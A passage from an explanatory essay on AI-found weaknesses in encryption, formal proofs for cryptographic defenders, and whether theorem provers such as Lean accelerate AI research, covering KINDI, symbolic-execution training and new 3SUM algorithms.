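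The statement does not name the affected schemes, but it says these schemes rely on different mathematics from NIST's post-quantum standards and recommends moving to those standards faster. This suggests the weaknesses are in older public-key methods. Three days earlier, US agencies had warned of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A weakness can fall well short of a break, as with seven-round AES, but outsiders cannot tell how serious these weaknesses are.

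Secrecy gives defenders time only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but many organisations will take longer. Safeguards in closed models work to some extent. They stopped Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which also shows that they can block legitimate research. People can avoid these safeguards by using open-weight models, so the protection depends on those models remaining too weak to repeat the discoveries until the migration is complete. Nobody outside the two companies has enough information to estimate how long that will be.

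### Proofs for defenders

Formal proof is more useful for building encryption than for breaking it. A cryptographer typically argues for a scheme's security with a reduction, which shows how to turn any attacker A on the scheme into a program B that solves the hard problem underneath:

```
chance that A breaks the scheme ≤ L × chance that B solves the problem + a tiny error
```

L measures how much security the reduction loses. If L is 2²⁰, a problem with 128-bit security guarantees only about 108 bits for the scheme. A proof assistant can check the reduction, and a separate proof can show that the code follows the scheme's specification. Neither proof shows that the underlying problem is hard. A flawless reduction would not have stopped the attack on HAWK, because the underlying problem was easier than HAWK's designers thought.

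CryptanalysisBench gives a rough idea of how much the two kinds of proof could prevent. The models broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength. Ten of these had a bug in the reference code, such as a pointer error that skipped part of the message. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would have exposed these bugs. Two others had gaps in their specifications, so even code proven to match them could be insecure, though an attempt at a security proof might have revealed the gaps.

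The last two had design flaws. One was SpoC, a lightweight encryption scheme that skipped a scrambling step when the message was empty. An attacker could recover the whole key with two queries, and Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both found the same two queries.

The other was KINDI, a post-quantum scheme that two parties use to agree on a secret key. Its designers had published a proof of security, and Mythos 5 found an attack that exploits an error in it. The proof relied on a lemma that, in simplified form, Lean could express like this:

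```
theorem unique_ciphertext (c₁ c₂ : Ciphertext)
    (h : decrypt c₁ = decrypt c₂) : c₁ = c₂
```

According to the lemma, no two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same result. This is false, because small changes to an encrypted message can leave the result unchanged. Because of the lemma, KINDI omitted a standard safeguard, in which the receiver encrypts the result again and compares it with what arrived. Without this check, an attacker can send altered messages, observe which ones still decrypt to the same result, and gradually work out the secret key.

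Lean would have rejected any proof of this lemma. A free prover that tried both the lemma and its negation, as Leanstral did with properties of Rust code, might also have found two messages that refute it. The designers would have had to write the lemma and KINDI's definitions in Lean first, and nobody appears to have tried this with KINDI. But a small research group could use a free prover for this kind of check before submitting a design, without showing an unpublished scheme to an AI company.

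Verified code will matter more as organisations hurry to replace their encryption, because the new schemes need new software, and new software has bugs. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies are calling for a faster change. In June, before these warnings, Bernstein (2026) asked how many post-quantum signature keys attackers would be able to break because of exploitable bugs in the new programs. He argues for using an older elliptic-curve signature together with each post-quantum one, so that a bug in the new code alone would not let an attacker forge a signature. CIRG also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The older scheme in such a pair protects less if AI has weakened it, but it still helps as long as breaking it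 is impractical.

Cryptographic code is a good target for formal verification because it is short, changes rarely and has an exact public specification. A full proof has to cover memory use and timing as well as the output. People verified some cryptographic code, such as HACL*, before strong AI provers existed, and Google DeepMind's agents have since verified part of Signal's cryptographic code.

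## Whether provers speed up AI research

Provers could speed up AI research in four ways. Researchers can use a proof checker to reward a model for correct proofs without human graders, and they can use large libraries of checked proofs as training data. Mathematical ability can lead to faster algorithms, and proofs can replace some of the human review of AI-written code. There is some evidence for each, but much of it comes from closed models or from mathematics with no practical use so far.

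### Rewards without human graders

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score every attempt. A program can compare a model's numerical answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model writes. But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and tests cover only some inputs. Lean checks every step of a proof, and can do so for millions of attempts.

This clearly helps to train provers. It matters to AI research in general only if practice on formal proofs also makes a model better at something else, such as ordinary mathematics or programming, and most of the published gains don't show that. Kim and Yun rewarded individual proof steps and raised one model's score on MiniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. The same model's score on ProofNet went from 19.1% to 19.0%. Both benchmarks consist of Lean problems, so even a large gain would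 not have shown that the training improves reasoning in ordinary language.

### A controlled experiment with C programs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test of transfer, though it did not use Lean proofs. It examined whether reading the output of Soteria, an open-source symbolic execution tool, would help a language model understand C. Symbolic execution is also the method that CrossHair applies to Python.

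The test has 500 tasks from a software verification competition. The model receives a C program and a property, such as "this program always stops", and has to decide whether the property holds. It holds in half the tasks. Slightly simplified, one program is:

```
unsigned int x = any_number();
if (x > 0)
    while (x != 0)
        x = x - 2;
```

If x starts even, it reaches 0 and the loop ends. If it starts odd, it reaches 1, and subtracting 2 wraps round to the largest unsigned number, which is also odd. So x never equals 0 and the loop runs forever. Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, correctly predicted that the number would wrap round but still answered that the loop must end.

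The researchers ran Soteria on about a million C files from GitHub and kept 3,208 traces in which it had proved that a bug occurs on every feasible input. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on those traces for about ten minutes:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 49.4% |
| Original, reasoning first | 48.0% |
| Trained on traces, answering directly | 56.7% |
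| Trained on traces, reasoning first | 67.3% |

The traces and the reasoning each had little effect alone, but together they added 17.9 percentage points. The model also got better at detecting endless loops and conflicts between threads, which Soteria does not check for. Training it on the same 3,208 C files without the traces made it worse, so the extra C code does not explain the improvement.

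Overall accuracy rose much less, by 2.7 points, because accuracy on programs without a violation fell from 90.7% to 78.0%. Most of that drop occurred because the trained model ran out of space while reasoning. The test is also close to the training material, since both are about finding faults in C. A small model also has more to learn than a large one, and Claude Opus 4.7 detected 92.0% of the violations with no such training.

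Bayer and colleagues cite five earlier studies as evidence that training on Lean proofs improves mathematical reasoning, but they describe at least one of the five as work on theorem proving itself. The case for broad transfer from Lean proofs is therefore still weak. Free provers provide clearer evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from general ability to theorem proving. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, overtook Leanstral on PutnamBench, although the team that tested it did not train it further. DeepSeek may have included many Lean proofs in the model's original training, in which case those proofs may also have contributed to its general ability.

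### Machine-written libraries as training data

Until 2025, people wrote nearly all formal mathematics by hand. Hales describes how quickly this changed. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported that AI had formalised 130,000 lines of topology in two weeks. In May, a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks in the ATLAS project. In September, Jared Lichtman announced the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

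If a line averages 10 tokens, Mathlib's 2.5 million lines come to only 25 million tokens. A trillion lines would be 10 trillion tokens, roughly as much text as developers use to train a large general-purpose model. Web text on that scale is full of errors, whereas every theorem in a checked library follows from its assumptions.

However, line counts overstate how much a model can learn from a proof. In March the company Math Inc. formalised the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, and later pruning cut this to about 200,000. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later there was a 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked. A model trained on the first version would process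 more than 200 times as much text for the same theorem.

Extra data can also lower a model's performance. Qwen3-8B performed worse when trained on all 34,495 of Soteria's usable traces than when trained on the 3,208 that the researchers had selected. To test ATLAS fairly, researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without, and compare them on tasks outside Lean.

A library can help provers even if no model trains on it. A prover can use its lemmas, and people can use its definitions to state new theorems. A library used this way helps AI research directly only where researchers want to prove theorems about AI, such as that a training method converges. Leading laboratories can produce such libraries themselves, as Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, so a public library is more valuable to groups that can't afford to generate one.

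### Lower exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0. For the list −7, −2, 3, 4, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades nobody could lower either exponent.

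Computer scientists came to assume that nobody would ever lower the exponent in the running time for 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), and used this to judge other problems. If a fast method for a new problem would also give a fast method for 3SUM, they concluded that the new problem was probably hard too. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model had found the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

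Both problems can be turned into a search for triangles in a network, and then into a question about multiplying matrices. Multiplying an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N, gives N² entries, each a sum of D terms. If the matrices record which points are connected, each entry counts the neighbours that two points share, which is the number of triangles that connecting them would complete.

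Suppose that only N²/√D of the entries are needed. There were two obvious ways to get them:

```
one entry at a time:   D × N²/√D = N² × √D steps
the whole product:     slightly more than N² steps
new algorithm:         about N² / D^0.063 steps
```

The new algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks a large multiplication into a tree of smaller and smaller ones. The algorithm skips every branch that contributes only to unneeded entries. Coppersmith's method uses a formula by Arnold Schönhage in which many entries share branches, and skipping would save little if each needed entry had its own set. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other formulas and failed.

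Researchers had already worked out how to convert dozens of problems into one another, mainly to show that they were hard. Because of these conversions, the speed-up now applies to many of those problems, including a standard way of comparing tree-structured documents. Converting loses some of the saving. The exponent falls by 0.0017 for a problem about triangles whose weights sum to 0, by about half as much for 3SUM and by about a third as much for shortest paths.

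### How much time the new algorithms save

For 3SUM, the ratio of the old running time to the new one is

```
n^2 / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008
for n = 1,000,000,000:   10^(9 × 0.0008) = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017
```

The saving is less than 2% for 3SUM with a billion numbers, and about 0.7% for shortest paths in a network of a million points. These figures leave out constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous", so in practice the new algorithms would be much slower than the old ones. Even without those factors, the new 3SUM algorithm would not be twice as fast until the input reached 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁷⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

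The authors expect better exponents. They had already generated slightly better ones with Claude, but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated.

Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a faster way to do it would be valuable to AI developers. But the new algorithm saves time only if most entries of the product can be skipped, and a network normally needs every entry. The matrices in a language model also have the wrong shape for the algorithm. The main theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸. In a language model, D is often 4,096, so N would have to be at least about 10⁶⁵. Even the most general version of the theorem requires N to be about 10³⁰.

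One consequence concerns language models, which use an operation called attention to relate each token in a text to the others. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain method of updating attention after small changes was the best possible if a conjecture about matrices was true. The new algorithm refutes part of that conjecture, so their result no longer rules out a better method in some cases, but nobody has found one yet.

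By comparison, *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, an essay on AI progress, says that Google's AlphaEvolve would speed up some of the company's model training by about 1%. That is similar to the percentage for 3SUM, but it applies to real training runs. AlphaEvolve is an AI system that proposes changes to programs, runs the changed programs and keeps the ones that score well. For this kind of improvement, measuring the program is more useful than proving a theorem about it.

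The same is true of OpenAI's 722 papers from October. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that, as far as he knows, none of the results has a direct practical use. One speeds up the Fourier transform, which is used throughout engineering, but only by lowering the exponent on a logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Aaronson also thinks that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics leads to applications. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some practical. He may well be right, but this would take years and depend on further work by people or AI systems.

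### Discovery and confirmation

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the previous six months. That is 16 times the earlier record rate of four in a year. The problems are ranked by how often papers mention them, which is weak evidence of how useful they are to AI developers. The count does identify a large burst of progress in which to examine the contribution of formal proof, but it would not be evidence about provers if the AI models had made their discoveries without them.

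In the best-documented cases, it mostly came afterwards:

| Results | System that found them | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Added after the manuscripts |
| 372 open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Complete for 42% |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Internal Anthropic model | Added after the paper |
| Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models with Alpöge | Proof released in Lean |
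| 27 proposed solutions to Erdős problems | GPT-5.6, in Star Fleet Math | Part of the search |

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model solved the first group using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, people wrote up the solutions as manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised them. For the 372 problems, Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt. The 42% figure comes from Leech and colleagues. The model evidently did not need a finished formal proof to solve the other problems.

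The 3SUM algorithm was a by-product of work on cryptography. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic schemes whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, using 16 million output tokens and no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams' account of the discovery does not mention Lean, and Anthropic used a model to verify the main results in Lean only after the two had finished writing the paper.

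Star Fleet Math, a program built by Colin Snyder, is an example of the other approach. It runs up to 20 copies of GPT-5.6 on separate problems. Whenever Lean accepts a lemma, the program stores it with its dependencies so that later proofs can build on it. The program also has Claude Fable review each answer, and can then ask Snyder to look at it. One of the proposed solutions is about numbers made by multiplying powers of three given bases, such as 2, 3 and 5. Every large enough whole number is a sum of different numbers of this kind, none of which divides another. For example, 19 = 4 + 6 + 9.

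Lean's error messages probably helped shape the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since it is hard to see how anyone could assemble 17 million lines without them. Lean's importance for confirming the proof is clearer. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, whereas two researchers took nearly a month to study the much shorter argument about seven-round AES.

This kind of confirmation is often needed. A counterexample can be easy to check, but a proof that something is true in every case may take months to read. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026 to the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim by Erdős about points in the plane. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared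 with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's release is also about a fifth, 78 out of 372.

Formal proof may have contributed more than the table suggests. If OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models with rewards from Lean, that training may have improved the reasoning the models later did without Lean. Neither company has published an experiment that would settle this.

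### Proofs about research code

AI developers could also use provers to check their own software. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), an interview with Lean's creator, Ben Lorica argues that code has become easy to generate and that verifying it is now one of the main challenges. Kripner and Straka similarly expect human verification to hold back innovation as AI produces more code and proofs.

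Some errors in research code are hard to notice because they make the results look better. If a bug lets a language model see later tokens during training, for example, it can copy the token it is meant to predict and score extremely well. A theorem could rule this out:

```
theorem no_peeking (x y : Nat → Token) (t : Nat)
    (h : ∀ s, s ≤ t → x s = y s) : output x t = output y t
```

The theorem is that if two texts x and y agree up to position t, the model's output at position t is the same for both. A programmer can also test in minutes whether later text affects the output, by changing a later token and comparing the outputs at t. A proof adds more when the code has many special cases, for example because it splits long texts among several chips.

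Computer arithmetic makes such proofs harder. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

```
softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + ... + e^(x_n))
```

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the output of softmax, and Lean can prove this for real numbers. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so a program that follows the softmax formula directly fails on a score of 100, while one that subtracts the largest score first works. The two programs are equivalent in a theorem about real numbers. TorchLean, a project to formalise neural networks in Lean, has to account for this difference if its theorems are to apply to programs people run.

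There is little public evidence that AI companies check their own research code with formal proofs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have applied formal proof to mathematics, open-source libraries and Signal's protocol. Several members of Bayer's team work at Amazon Web Services, but the team used a formal tool to make training data, not to check the training program. No published case appears to show proofs replacing human review of a leading laboratory's training code, though laboratories have little reason to publish such work.

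### Questions that only experiments can answer

Even perfect code leaves most questions in AI research open. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new dataset, reward or model design works better. For example, the training method CISPO did well in MiniMax's test on ordinary mathematics but badly in a test on Lean proofs. Theorems about its formula would not have predicted both results.

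If a fraction f of the time in a project goes on work that a prover can do, and the prover makes that work s times as fast, then

```
overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)
```

If f, the share of project time spent on work the prover can do, is 10% and the prover is ten times as fast as a person, the project finishes about 1.10 times as fast. An infinitely fast prover would raise the speedup only to 1.11. Nobody has measured f for AI research. It is probably small when researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs, and larger when AI agents write code faster than people can review it.

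Speeding up one stage of research can also move the delay to another. If AI helps researchers produce ideas and code faster, more ideas may have to wait to be tested. The largest tests need thousands of expensive chips, which a prover does not supply.

### What free provers add for small groups

Free provers help most with research on provers themselves. Kripner and Straka released everything needed to repeat their work on NanoProof, so other groups can change one part and measure the effect. They found, for example, that 18% of otherwise valid proof steps led back to a goal the prover was already trying to prove, and that these steps could be discarded safely. Forcing more variety in how steps begin raised the success rate by 2 percentage points when the prover had little time to search. Outsiders can't run such experiments on AlphaProof because it is closed.

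A small group could also run Bayer and colleagues' experiment, since it used a free tool, a free model and ten minutes of training. Such groups can test training ideas that larger developers may then adopt, but a result on a model with 8 billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times as large.

Small groups that want new mathematics can get further by renting a closed model. Star Fleet Math uses Lean, which is free, but GPT-5.6 writes the proofs. An open-weight model would be cheaper. At DeepSeek's output price, the 16 million tokens used to find the 3SUM algorithm would cost about $10, but nobody has shown that an open-weight model could have found it.

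The leading laboratories gain much less from free provers because they already have stronger internal models and already use Lean, which is free to everyone. A downloadable prover could still save them some work if outsiders publish a better training method or a useful library, which the laboratories could then copy and use with far more computing power.
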